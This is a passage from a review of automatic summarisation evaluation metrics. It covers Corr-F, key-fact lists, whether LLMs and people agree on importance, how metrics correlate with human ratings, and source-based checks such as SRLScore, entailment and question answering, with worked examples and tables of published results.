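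No way of handling unsupported content can make up for having only one reference. *References Matter* (2025) measured the effect on three datasets with several human summaries for most documents, ranking summarisation systems 100 times with references drawn at random each time. With one reference per document, the rankings by BLEU and ROUGE agreed only weakly to moderately from one draw to the next, and some pairs of rankings were negatively correlated. Metrics that compare meaning gave more stable rankings, which is encouraging for Corr-F, although the experiment did not include it. The human summaries also averaged a ROUGE-L of only 25 to 29 out of 100 when scored against each other.

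Corr-F could apply the same principle to several references by averaging the weights from each. This would give the highest weight to the source facts that most writers mention, much as the Pyramid method does. Xu and colleagues planned to extend their work to datasets with multiple references.

### Lists of key facts

Some newer metrics replace the reference with a list of key facts. Song, Su and colleagues (2024), in *FineSurE*, define a key fact as a concise sentence that conveys one key piece of information and names at most two or three entities, such as people or places. An LLM checks which key facts a reader could infer from the summary, and which of its sentences express them. This gives two scores:

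completeness = key facts found in the summary / all key facts

conciseness = summary sentences that match a key fact / all summary sentences.

Suppose the key facts of the Eastmere article are the closure, its start in March, its six-month length and the ferry. A program writes: "Eastmere will close its harbour bridge in March. A free ferry will carry walkers. The mayor opposed the plan." The summary covers three of the four key facts, so completeness is 0.75. Two of its three sentences match a key fact, so conciseness is 0.67.

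Completeness measures omission directly, while Corr-F measures it through a correlation. But completeness counts every key fact equally, unlike the Pyramid method. Neither completeness nor conciseness measures faithfulness, as *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (2026) points out. The invented sentence about the mayor's opposition lowers conciseness, but a true sentence about the cracks would lower it by the same amount. If the invention were part of the sentence about the ferry, it would lower neither score. FineSurE therefore has a separate test for faithfulness.

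Song and colleagues tested FineSurE's completeness scores on 2,500 news summaries, for which people had listed the key facts and marked which ones each summary contained. When FineSurE used the human list, its scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.688 with the human scores. With a list that GPT-4 extracted, the correlation was 0.571, higher than for ROUGE-1 (0.484) or BERTScore (0.455). The human scores were based on the same human list, which probably raised the first correlation, so the second is a better guide to performance where nobody has written a list.

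Song and colleagues think people are best suited to choosing the key facts, because they know the priorities of fields such as medicine or sales. When no human list is available, FineSurE can derive one from a reference summary. The list then depends on one writer again, and an unsupported statement in the reference could become a key fact that no faithful summary would contain.

Other methods start from the source. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026), an LLM proposes key facts and then reviews them. Human experts settle the cases it rejects, and only facts that everyone accepts as key enter the list. This should make the list reliable, but it removes facts that only some readers would want. The Pyramid method would give those facts a low weight instead.

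*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes a tool that leaves more of the decision to its users. An LLM extracts facts from the transcript of a witness's testimony and gives the page and line numbers for each. The tool then shows which facts a summary covers fully or partly and what is missing, so a user can look up a missing fact and judge whether it matters.

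### Whether models and people agree on importance

Letting an LLM write the list makes sense only if it ranks information much as the people who will use the summary would. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this with 13 models. Each model summarised the same texts in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words, on the assumption that it would drop the least important information first. The texts were abstracts of medical trials, sections of papers in computational linguistics and astrophysics, and transcripts of meetings. For each kind of text, the experimenters wrote questions that a summary might answer and measured how much of each answer remained in the summaries. Eighteen experts also rated the importance of the questions.

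Each model was consistent across repeated runs, with correlations of at least 0.96. The models' correlation with the experts averaged only 0.24, and no model exceeded 0.35. All three physicians gave a trial's statistical results the highest rating, 5 out of 5, but the priority of these results in the models' summaries was equivalent to 2.5 on the same scale.

The experts did not agree closely with each other either. Their correlations were 0.60 for meetings, 0.46 for medical trials, 0.26 for computational linguistics and 0.16 for astrophysics, averaging 0.37. Their disagreement therefore explains only part of the gap between models and experts, because the models also agreed weakly with the experts on meetings and trials, where the experts agreed most. Asking the models to rate the questions directly worked better than inferring their priorities from their summaries. GPT-4o's ratings were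 the closest to the experts', with an average correlation of 0.53.

A more recent comparison found that models do about as well as a single human reader. In *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) used 120 web pages, each highlighted by at least 12 people for their own use. They asked LLMs to rank the sentences by importance and kept the top fifth. Readers tend to highlight early and long sentences, so the researchers compared each popular sentence with unmarked sentences of similar length and position on the same page.

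GPT-5.4 kept 38.4% of the popular sentences and 19.9% of the comparable ones. Averaged by page, the gap was 19.6 percentage points. For a single reader, scored the same way against the other readers, it was 18.2 points. A word-counting method from 1958 had a gap of 8.8 points, so part of what readers choose is easy to predict. Nakayashiki and Watanabe work for Glasp, a company that makes highlighting software, and the readers were its users, who may not be typical. They also dropped 38% of the popular sentences because those had no comparable partner.

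Nakayashiki and Watanabe say they cannot fully explain why the two studies differ. Highlighting a page for oneself is a different task from rating abstract questions, and their models ranked sentences on request instead of writing summaries. The earlier study also found that asking models directly brought them closer to people. *Attention Flows* (2026) compares summaries themselves. It matches each sentence in a summary of a novel to the chapters it describes, then compares how human and LLM writers distribute their sentences over the book.

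When a model is asked to list the key facts, the wording of the prompt may matter as much as the choice of model. Nakayashiki and Watanabe found that the framing of the prompt could change the models' agreement with readers by a factor of two.

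## Whether the score agrees with human judgement

Judging by their formulas, Corr-F and Corr-A should respond to which source facts a summary covers and mostly miss errors in how it reports them. Xu and colleagues tested whether the metrics match human judgement in a small study of the 50 XSum articles that Hardy and colleagues had used for their highlights. They compared the content weights with passages that readers marked in the articles, then compared the Corr-F and Corr-A scores of three summarisation systems with scores from other metrics.

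### Readers' marks as content weights

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, saw an article and its reference summary, with one fact or argument of the summary in bold. They had to highlight whatever in the article supported the bold text. They could pick up to four passages and 50 words for a fact, and up to five passages and 20 words for an argument. Three workers annotated each article at each level.

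Each word in the article then gets the share of workers who highlighted it for a given summary fact:

m(k, j) = workers who highlighted word k for summary fact j / workers who saw fact j in bold.

The weight of a source fact is the average of m over its words, averaged again over all the facts in the summary. The calculation for arguments has the same form.

Suppose three workers look for text that supports "Eastmere will close its harbour bridge for six months". All three highlight "six months" in the clause "the repairs will take six months", and one also highlights "repairs". The clause's six words have the values 0, 0.33, 0, 0, 1 and 1, so its weight is their average, 0.39. Nobody highlights the sentence about the detour, so its weight is 0.

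Xu and colleagues correlated these human weights with the automatic weights from the reference. They also made a cruder comparison based only on whether a source fact was selected at all.

| Pearson correlation between human and automatic | Facts | Arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Selections (weight above 0 or not) | 0.73 | 0.48 |

They conclude that the automatic method finds the facts that people consider important but weights them differently. Corr-F, however, is a correlation between weights, so the lower figure, 0.31, is the relevant one. Its square is about 0.10, so the automatic weights account for only about a tenth of the variation in the human ones.

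If the workers and the program each selected half of the source facts, the 0.73 would mean that they agreed on about 86% of them. Part of this agreement may come from length, though. A source fact with many arguments is more likely to contain a highlighted word and to have at least one pair of arguments above the 0.6 threshold, whatever it is about. Xu and colleagues did not check how well length alone would predict the workers' selections.

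The correlation of 0.48 for arguments is hard to interpret. Corr-A has no threshold, so nearly every source argument should have a weight above 0. If every argument counted as selected, the correlation would be undefined. The program presumably applied another rule that the paper does not describe.

Careless marking by the workers may have lowered all four figures, and the paper does not report how often they agreed with each other. In *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), five crowd workers and three experts rated the same summaries, and the correlation between the two groups' average ratings was close to 0. Xu and colleagues' workers may well have done better, because finding support for a given phrase is a more concrete task than rating a summary.

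A more serious limitation is that the workers saw only the reference and were never asked to judge whether a generated summary was faithful or complete. The study therefore tests the weights used in Corr-F but not the score itself.

### Three systems in the same order

For the score itself, the evidence is a ranking of three systems. The table gives Corr-F followed by Corr-A.

| Set-up | PtGen | TConvS2S | BertSumAbs |
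|---|---|---|---|
| 50 articles, against the workers' weights | 0.218 / 0.243 | 0.227 / 0.246 | 0.251 / 0.266 |
| 50 articles, against the reference's weights | 0.582 / 0.573 | 0.620 / 0.628 | 0.671 / 0.653 |
| The same, later corrected | 0.641 / 0.611 | 0.658 / 0.650 | 0.708 / 0.680 |
| Full test set, against the reference's weights | 0.596 / 0.623 | 0.616 / 0.636 | 0.655 / 0.683 |
| The same, later corrected | 0.601 / 0.627 | 0.616 / 0.640 | 0.658 / 0.687 |
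| Full test set, weaker SRL tool | 0.664 / 0.620 | 0.700 / 0.650 | 0.715 / 0.670 |

BertSumAbs ranks first, TConvS2S second and PtGen last in every row. The scores in the top row are low because the human and automatic weights agree only loosely. Even the reference's own weights score only 0.31 on facts by this measure. PtGen and TConvS2S differ by 0.01 on facts and 0.003 on arguments, and Xu and colleagues give no confidence intervals.

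They later fixed some minor problems in their program and published the corrected scores in its code repository. The order of the systems stayed the same. On the 50 articles, PtGen's Corr-F had been 0.04 below TConvS2S's. The correction raised PtGen's score by 0.06 and more than halved the gap. On the full test set of 11,334 articles, no score moved by more than about 0.005.

The bottom row shows the results with an older SRL tool, whose F1 on a standard test is 81.6 instead of 86.5. Xu and colleagues say that the better tool widens the margins between systems. It does widen BertSumAbs's lead over TConvS2S in Corr-F, from 0.015 to 0.039, but it narrows the gap between TConvS2S and PtGen from 0.036 to 0.020. The older tool also raised every system's Corr-F by 0.06 to 0.08, while the best and worst systems are only 0.06 apart. Corr-F scores from different SRL tools are therefore not comparable,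 even though the ranking of the systems did not change.

ROUGE and BERTScore put the three systems in the same order as Corr-F on the full test set. This is reassuring, but it means the ranking gives no reason to prefer Corr-F to ROUGE. Xu and colleagues say the order also matches the precision scores of HROUGE, a metric based on readers' highlights, for both single words and word pairs. Their figures support this only for single words, where TConvS2S is barely ahead of PtGen (7.64 to 7.62). On word pairs, PtGen is ahead (3.25 to 3.16). On recall, PtGen beats both other systems.

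A metric that ranked three systems at random would produce the expected order one time in six. Researchers usually want a result that chance would produce less than one time in 20, and a correct order of four systems, with a chance of one in 24, would just have met that standard. The test was even easier than one in six suggests, because BertSumAbs is also well ahead on ROUGE and BERTScore. That leaves only the order of TConvS2S and PtGen, which a random ranking would get right half the time.

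In human evaluations, TConvS2S did better than PtGen on choice of content but worse on faithfulness. Readers answered more questions correctly from TConvS2S summaries in Narayan and colleagues' experiment, and judges who saw Hardy and colleagues' highlights also preferred TConvS2S. Both results agree with Corr-F. Maynez and colleagues' annotators, however, found 24.7% of PtGen's summaries free of hallucination and 21.5% of TConvS2S's, which reverses Corr-F's order. PtGen's advantage in extrinsic hallucinations alone was statistically significant.

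That reversal is also uncertain. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, found factual errors in more than 96% of PtGen's XSum summaries, compared with 92% across four systems that included TConvS2S. Because nearly all the summaries contain errors, PtGen and TConvS2S are hard to separate on faithfulness. Corr-F's ranking fits the evidence on content, which is what its formula measures, but there is little evidence that it reflects faithfulness.

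### Four articles where Corr-F and BERTScore differ

Xu and colleagues also discuss four articles for which their metrics and BERTScore rank two summaries differently. The table gives paraphrases of the references and the summaries.

| Reference | Generated summary | Corr-F | Corr-A | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's emperor Akihito wishes to abdicate | BertSumAbs: he may become the country's next president | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
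| | TConvS2S: he will step down, in Tokyo | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Dick Advocaat has resigned as manager of the football club Sunderland | BertSumAbs: he has left by mutual consent after eight games | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| | PtGen: the club has appointed him as manager | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| A Chinese space capsule has brought three crew members back to Earth | BertSumAbs: China has landed its first space flight | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
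| | TConvS2S: China has launched its first robotic mission | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| A council will employ staff to help young people with mental health problems | BertSumAbs: a new academy will train people with such problems | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| | TConvS2S: a new academy for children with such problems will open | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.67 |

The Advocaat example is the clearest success for Corr-F and Corr-A. BERTScore gives the two summaries the same score, although one has Advocaat leaving the club and the other has him joining it. Corr-F and Corr-A score the wrong one far lower. They also do not penalise "eight games", a detail that appears in the article but not in the reference.

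In the Akihito example, both metrics rightly score the summary in which he steps down higher. But the absurd summary about the presidency still gets a Corr-F of 0.68, slightly above BertSumAbs's average of 0.66 for the whole test set, so someone who saw only that score would have no reason to suspect a problem.

Xu and colleagues count the space capsule example as a weakness and describe the error as one invented word, "robotic", in an otherwise correct fact. The TConvS2S summary also reports a launch where the reference has a return, yet it has the highest Corr-F in the table. Corr-A does better by scoring the two summaries almost equally, but it does not score the one with the robotic mission lower. Their other example of a weakness is the mental health academy, which the article mentions only once. In that example, BERTScore gives the correct summary a higher score, but Corr-F and Corr-A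 do not.

These examples show what kinds of mistake the metrics can catch or miss, but not how often either happens, because the authors chose them from cases of disagreement.

### Ranking systems and ranking summaries

Later studies usually test a metric against human ratings in two ways. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2021) defines them as follows for a set of systems that all summarise the same articles.

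- System-level correlation averages each system's metric scores and human ratings over all the articles, then correlates the two lists of averages.
- Summary-level correlation compares the metric's scores with the human ratings for the different summaries of one article, then averages this correlation over all the articles.

A system-level correlation shows whether the metric can pick the better program, and a summary-level correlation whether it can pick the better summary of a given article. Both often use Kendall's τ, which, when there are no ties, is

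τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

A metric can agree perfectly with human judgement on one level and fail to agree on the other. Suppose three systems summarise two articles, and people give each system's two summaries the same rating.

| System | Human rating, both articles | Metric, article 1 | Metric, article 2 | Metric, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
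| B | 4 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.45 |
| C | 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.40 |

The averages rank the systems correctly, so the system-level τ is 1. For article 1, the metric orders two of the three pairs correctly, so τ is 0.33. For article 2, it orders only one correctly, so τ is −0.33. The summary-level correlation is the average of these two values, 0.

Xu and colleagues do not report system-level or summary-level correlations with human ratings, because nobody rated the summaries. Their ranking of three systems resembles a system-level test, but it uses other metrics instead of human ratings. The study has no similar test at the summary level.

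### How many systems a test needs

A correlation from a small sample can be far from the true one. Deutsch and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping. They drew systems and articles at random from the original data, allowing repeats, and recomputed the correlation. After doing this many times, they took the middle 95% of the results as a confidence interval.

On the SummEval ratings, which cover 16 systems and 100 articles, the confidence interval for ROUGE-2's system-level τ ran from −0.09 to 0.84. The share of system pairs in the wrong order is (1 − τ)/2, so ROUGE-2 might misorder fewer than a tenth of the pairs or more than half. With 58 systems from the 2008 Text Analysis Conference, the interval was narrower, from 0.49 to 0.74.

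To check the intervals, Deutsch and colleagues split the systems and articles in half, computed an interval from one half, and looked at whether it contained the correlation in the other. When they resampled both systems and articles, the 95% intervals for system-level correlation did so 82% to 98% of the time, depending on the dataset. The rate was only 58% to 70% when they resampled just the articles. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the choice of systems. The full XSum test set gives precise average scores for PtGen, TConvS2S and BertSumAbs, but a correlation across only three systems stays uncertain however many articles are used.

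Claiming that one metric is better than another takes even more evidence. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference that exists. To measure it, Deutsch and colleagues made a worse version of ROUGE-1 that used only a random part of each summary, and counted how often each test detected that it was worse. A permutation test detected the difference most often. It puts the two metrics' scores on the same scale, swaps them at random for about half of the summaries, and counts how often the swapped data give a larger difference than the real data. Williams' test, which is popular in machine translation, almost never detected the difference.

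One study used permutation tests to compare ten metrics on three sets of human ratings. Only BERTScore and QAEval, which checks whether a summary answers questions drawn from the reference, beat ROUGE in several settings. The study did not test Corr-F or Corr-A.

In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022), Deutsch, Dror and Roth later tested how well metrics agree with human ratings on pairs of systems with similar scores. New systems are usually only slightly better than old ones, and papers that reported progress on the CNN and Daily Mail dataset claimed an average gain of 0.5 ROUGE-1 points. Among pairs no further apart than that, ROUGE's τ with human ratings was 0.08 on one dataset and 0.00 on another, compared with 0.45 and 0.73 over all pairs. BERTScore's τ on SummEval fell from 0.77 over all pairs to 0.42 on the closest fifth. There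 are few such pairs, so these figures are uncertain, but they suggest that much of a metric's apparent success comes from easy comparisons. Xu and colleagues did not test Corr-F on a close pair, since BertSumAbs beats TConvS2S by 6.6 ROUGE-1 points and TConvS2S beats PtGen by 2.2.

### Benchmarks with human ratings

A metric can be tested against human judgement on SummEval and FRANK, two collections of rated summaries. For SummEval, Fabbri and colleagues had experts rate 1,600 summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Two of these, relevance (the choice of important content) and consistency (faithfulness to the source), correspond to the two claims made for Corr-F. The experts agreed poorly at first (0.41, where 1 is full agreement) but reached 0.71 after reviewing their disagreements in a second round.

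At the system level, BERTScore F1 had a τ of 0.43 with relevance and 0.04 with consistency, while BERTScore recall had 0.31 with relevance and 0.66 with consistency. The average length of the passages a system copied had a τ of 0.65 with consistency, and only two of the metrics did better. A new metric should beat a measure of copying before anyone credits it with detecting errors.

FRANK covers 2,250 summaries from XSum and the CNN/Daily Mail dataset. Three trained crowd workers judged each sentence and sorted errors into types, such as a wrong verb, a wrong person or thing, a wrong time or place, or content from outside the article. The workers' majority verdicts agreed closely with an expert's on a sample (a kappa of 0.86), which shows that crowd workers can judge faithfulness well when they are trained and the question is narrow enough.

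Pagnoni and colleagues found that pooling the two datasets inflates correlations. XSum summaries contain far more errors, so a metric that merely gives them lower scores will seem to agree with human judgement. They therefore report partial correlations, which remove the differences between datasets and between systems before comparing the scores. For one metric based on questions and answers, the partial correlation was 0.00. The table gives partial Pearson correlations for five others.

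| Metric | CNN and Daily Mail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| BERTScore precision, against the article | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Matching subject-relation-object triples | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| FactCC, a model trained to spot errors | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| DAE, which checks grammatical links by entailment | 0.25 | 0.04 |

No metric in the study scored above 0.18 on XSum, the only dataset anyone has tested Corr-F on. FactCC and DAE look better there by rank correlation, at 0.25 and 0.28. Matching triples, which like Corr-F compares extracted facts using embeddings, had a rank correlation of −0.45 on XSum, so summaries it scored higher tended to be less accurate.

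To see which errors each metric responds to, Pagnoni and colleagues removed one group of errors at a time and recomputed the correlations with human judgement. BERTScore's agreement with people came mainly from statements that the article could not confirm. It had a low correlation with errors inside an event, such as the wrong verb or participant. Corr-F also relies on embedding similarity and ignores roles, so it would probably have the same weakness.

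Agreement also depends on how people give their ratings. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022), which introduced the RoSE benchmark, reports that one version of BERTScore F1 had a system-level τ of 0.78 with ratings from people who compared each summary with a reference. With two procedures that did not use a reference, τ was −0.06 and −0.21. Corr-F also depends on a reference, so the choice of procedure could determine whether it appears to work. Xu and colleagues showed their workers the reference, which favours a reference-based metric.

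### No later test of Corr-F or Corr-A

Neither SummEval nor FRANK includes Corr-F or Corr-A, and there appears to be no later published test of either metric against human ratings of summaries. Huang and colleagues also omit both metrics from their 2021 table of eight ways to measure factual consistency. The paper by Xu and colleagues has 17 citations, according to a Heriot-Watt University record.

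SRLScore, which needs no reference summary, is the most closely related metric that has been tested against human judgement. *Evaluating Factual Consistency of Texts with Semantic Role Labeling* reports Pearson correlations with human ratings of 0.67 on 235 summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, 0.43 on SummEval and 0.20 on 239 XSum summaries. These figures are slightly high because the paper reports the best of three ways of comparing arguments for each dataset. Permutation tests found no significant difference between SRLScore and the other metrics designed for factual errors. The paper doesn't compare SRLScore with Corr-F, and names only one other metric that uses SRL to estimate factuality. Its results show that SRL facts can work on long, mostly copied summaries, but they are much less encouraging for XSum.

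Corr-F could be tested against existing human ratings, and the code is public. *Finding a Balanced Degree of Automation for Summary Evaluation* introduced PyrXSum, which has human Pyramid scores for summaries of 100 XSum articles. Those scores measure the coverage of important content, which Corr-F should be best at measuring. FRANK could be used to test how well Corr-F measures faithfulness.

### What metric tests look like now

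*A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) points out that some metrics correlate well with human ratings of a quality without measuring it. It recommends also testing whether a metric detects serious errors, for example by corrupting human-written summaries. Suitable corruptions for testing Corr-F would be swapped names, changed numbers and invented extra sentences, because, judging by its formula, it would probably miss many of them.

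A good metric should keep its score when a summary is reworded without changing its meaning. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) tests six reference-free metrics this way, using GPT-4o to reword the summaries. Nobody checked by hand that every edit kept the facts intact. The study also does not compare the metrics with human judgements, because such judgements are scarce for long documents.

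Other recent papers examine the parts of a metric as well as its final score. For *MAPLE* (2026), which evaluates medical summaries, people redid the yes-or-no decisions behind each automatic score for 160 outputs. They agreed with each other on 91.7% of 2,688 judgements and settled the rest by discussion, and every automatic score correlated strongly with its human counterpart. The study also replaced components and varied thresholds to see whether the results changed. Xu and colleagues tested the effect of replacing the SRL tool, but they report only one value, 0.6, for the similarity threshold.

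Reporting uncertainty has also become more common. Dejl and colleagues give bootstrapped confidence intervals for all their evaluation results. In their human check, the automatic verdicts matched people's 81.3% of the time, and they warn that the small sample may have exaggerated a difference between two of their metrics.

Correlations also depend on how much the summaries differ in quality. *CHI* (2026) reports both system-level and summary-level results on SummEval, but notes that 81.6% of SummEval's summaries have the maximum score for consistency. With so little variation, even a good metric would be unlikely to reach a high summary-level correlation. The XSum half of FRANK has the opposite problem, because nearly all its summaries contain errors.

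*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) sets a minimum squared correlation of 0.2 (a correlation of about 0.45) between an LLM judge and people for using the judge alongside human ratings. Below that, researchers should drop the judge's scores, or improve the judge and check it again on separate data. The rule concerns ratings of whole outputs, so it does not strictly apply to the weights of facts within an article. As a rough comparison, the squared correlation between Corr-F's weights and the human ones is 0.10.

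## Checking a summary against the source alone

A hospital that drafts a summary of a new patient's records has no human-written summary to compare it with, so it cannot use Corr-F. Many newer metrics need only the source document. They check whether the source supports each fact in the generated summary and average the results.

A program that starts from the summary looks for a match in the source for each statement, so an invented statement lowers the score but an omitted fact does not. Corr-F instead starts from each source fact and measures how strongly the summary reflects it.

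### Comparing role with role

SRLScore is the metric most similar to Corr-F, since it also uses SRL to extract facts. It compares each summary fact with the source facts, slot by slot, and averages the best matches.

The program gives each of the seven slots a weight of 1/7, then rescales the weights so that those of the filled slots add up to 1. In the swapped lawsuit, where "Acme sued Borel" in the source becomes "Borel sued Acme" in the summary, three slots are filled, so each of those has a weight of 1/3. Exact matching gave the earlier score of 0.33, and word vectors give a higher one.

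| Slot | Source | Summary | Similarity, exact matching | Similarity, word vectors (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Acme | Borel | 0 | 0.6 |
| Relation | sued | sued | 1 | 1 |
| Patient | Borel | Acme | 0 | 0.6 |
| **Score** | | | 0.33 | 0.73 |

Without rescaling, a perfect copy of the source sentence would score only 3/7, or 0.43, because four slots are empty. The last column shows the drawback of flexible matching. Word vectors allow "shut" to match "close", but they also make one company name resemble another, so the reversed lawsuit scores 0.73. That score still indicates the error more clearly than Corr-F, which gave a similar swap 0.998.

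*Evaluating Factual Consistency of Texts with Semantic Role Labeling* tests the effect of each design choice. The table gives Pearson correlations with human ratings of faithfulness, using the best available similarity measure for each dataset.

| Metric | CNN and Daily Mail | XSum | SummEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.34 | −0.01 | 0.13 |
| Three slots (agent, relation, patient) | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.41 |
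| Seven slots, fixed weights | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Seven slots, rescaled weights (SRLScore) | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.43 |

Rescaling helps on all three datasets, though not by a statistically significant amount. Even so, the correlation on XSum remains low.

In one XSum example, the source reports the retirement of the cricketer Chris Tremlett, but the summary calls him James. Human raters gave the summary 0, while SRLScore gave it 0.87. That score is consistent with a similarity based on shared words. Three of the five words in the summary's agent also occur in the source's agent, so that slot scores 0.6. The other two slots match exactly, so the average is 0.87.

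The other summary correctly paraphrases the source, which says that the head of the advertising group Dentsu will step down after an employee's suicide. The summary says that the chief executive will resign after a worker killed herself. Raters gave it 1, but SRLScore gave it 0.10. The agents share five words out of eight, "resign" and the time phrase match nothing, and the summary's second verb, "killed", has no counterpart.

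The paper attributes the first case to "strike-out scoring", in which human raters cut the score drastically for a single mistake, whereas SRLScore adds up partial credit. It suggests making the metric stricter. That would help with Tremlett, but it would make the Dentsu score worse unless the metric also got better at recognising paraphrases.

### Entailment

An entailment model can recognise many paraphrases without comparing slots. Given two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, it estimates the probability that the premise guarantees the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) write in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* that early metrics of this kind often did poorly because they gave the model the whole document and the whole summary at once. Later metrics split the source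 into segments, or extract relations between words, and combine the results.

*Faithful by Design* (2026) uses a simple check against the source. Three LLMs each summarised 200 clinical trials for three audiences, producing 1,800 summaries. An entailment model then took the trial record as the premise and each summary sentence as a hypothesis. The faithfulness score is the share of sentences with an entailment probability above 0.5.

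Here is the same check on a three-sentence summary of the Eastmere article, with invented probabilities.

| Summary sentence | Entailed | Contradicted | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastmere will close its harbour bridge in March. | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| The repairs will take two months. | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| The bridge opened in 1931. | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.93 |

One of the three sentences passes, so the score is 0.33. The other columns show the kind of fault in each failed sentence. The article contradicts the two months, but it neither confirms nor refutes the opening date.

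Entailment models can detect small changes that barely affect embedding similarity. In *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization*, Xie and Ni (2026) compared each of 100 news summaries with a correct summary of the same article. Of the 100, 57 contained a small planted error such as a wrong name, date or quantity. Average embedding similarity was 94 out of 100 for the faithful summaries and 93 for the altered ones. Average entailment probability was 84% for the faithful summaries and 21% for the altered ones.

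That test is easy because the model compared two short texts that differed in a few words. Errors that LLMs make on their own are harder to find by checking against a full source. In Sinha's test on ChatGPT's answers, a single entailment model set to catch 95% of hallucinations also flagged every faithful answer.

### Questions and answers

Another group of metrics checks summaries by question answering. As Ye and colleagues describe it, a program picks out key phrases in the summary and generates a question about each. A question-answering model answers the questions from the source, and the program checks whether the answers agree with the summary. For the summary "Eastmere will close its harbour bridge in March for two months of repairs", the program might generate the question "When will the bridge close?" and check whether the answer from the source is March.

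| Phrase in the summary | Generated question | Answer from the article | Agrees? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastmere | Which town will close its harbour bridge? | Eastmere | Yes |
| harbour bridge | What will Eastmere close? | harbour bridge | Yes |
| March | When will the bridge close? | March | Yes |
| two months | How long will the repairs take? | six months | No |

The score is 3/4, and the failed question shows a reader where the problem is. However, if answers are compared by counting shared words, "two months" gets half credit against "six months", and the score rises to 0.88. If the summary swaps the parties to a lawsuit and says "Borel sued Acme", the resulting question "Who sued Acme?" has no answer in the source, so the answering model must be able to return nothing instead of the nearest name.

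Running several models in sequence is also slow. *LongDocFACTScore* (Bishop, Xie and Ananiadou, 2023) cites an earlier estimate that one such metric, QAGS, would take four days on a single graphics processor to score the CNN and Daily Mail test set. Ye and colleagues left question-answering metrics out of their system partly because of the computation required.

### Using embeddings to find the right passage

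All these models handle long sources poorly because each can read only a limited amount of text at a time. Bishop and colleagues note that metrics cut off more than half of a long document on average, so a true statement drawn from the last pages may appear unsupported. Their solution, LongDocFACTScore, uses embeddings only to find the passages worth checking.

1. The program splits the source and the summary into sentences and computes an embedding for each.
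2. For each summary sentence, it finds the three source sentences with the highest cosine similarity, and adds the sentence before and after each one.
3. A separate metric scores the summary sentence against each of the three passages, and the program keeps the highest score.
4. The final score is the average over the summary sentences.

The separate metric in their tests is BARTScore, which uses the log probability that the language model BART assigns to one text given another. Step 2 depends on topical similarity, which embeddings measure well, and BARTScore is used to check whether the sentence is right about the topic.

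Bishop and colleagues tested this on summaries of research papers. The medical papers averaged about 3,200 tokens, and those in a second set, mostly physics, averaged about 6,500. The table gives Kendall's τ with human judgements of faithfulness. The first two columns come from Bishop and colleagues' own dataset, LongSciVerify, and the third from an existing one, LongEval.

| Metric | Medicine | Mostly physics | Medicine (LongEval) |
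|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| BERTScore | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| FactCC | −0.06 | −0.08 | −0.14 |
| QuestEval (questions and answers) | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| BARTScore alone | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| LongDocFACTScore | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.29 |

The gain in the first two columns is probably an overestimate. For each summary sentence, the LongSciVerify annotators saw only the two most similar passages from the paper, which a program had chosen by the cosine similarity of embeddings, as the metric does. If the support for a sentence lay elsewhere in the paper, both the annotators and the metric would have missed it. The LongEval annotators considered the entire article, and LongDocFACTScore was barely ahead of ROUGE-2 in that comparison, which used only 40 summaries.

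The evidence for using embeddings to search the source is better. On LongSciVerify, BARTScore had a τ of 0.610 when it compared each summary sentence with only the three nearest source passages, and 0.575 when it used every passage. The search also cut the time for 15 documents from 134 seconds to 8 seconds.

### Checking claim by claim

LLMs can do the whole check with fewer specialised parts. One model splits the summary into claims, and the same model or another decides whether the source supports each one. The result depends on how finely the first model splits the text, as the experiments on atomic claims showed, and on how often the support decisions are correct.

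The main public test is LLM-AggreFact, which combines eleven datasets of claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Its leaderboard ranks checkers by their average balanced accuracy across the datasets. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, ran their company's checker on all 29,320 test claims and compared the results with the leaderboard of 15 November 2026. *HalluGuard* (2025) gives the figures for Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose open model, from a year earlier.

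| Checker | Average of 11 datasets | CNN and Daily Mail summaries | XSum summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 79.5% | 76.5% | 75.0% |
| nimble-v4-max | 79.5% | 67.6% | 78.6% |
| Clef | 79.0% | 67.3% | 75.7% |
| Decider v1.2 | 78.7% | 65.5% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-32B (October 2025) | 77.6% | 69.1% | 76.3% |

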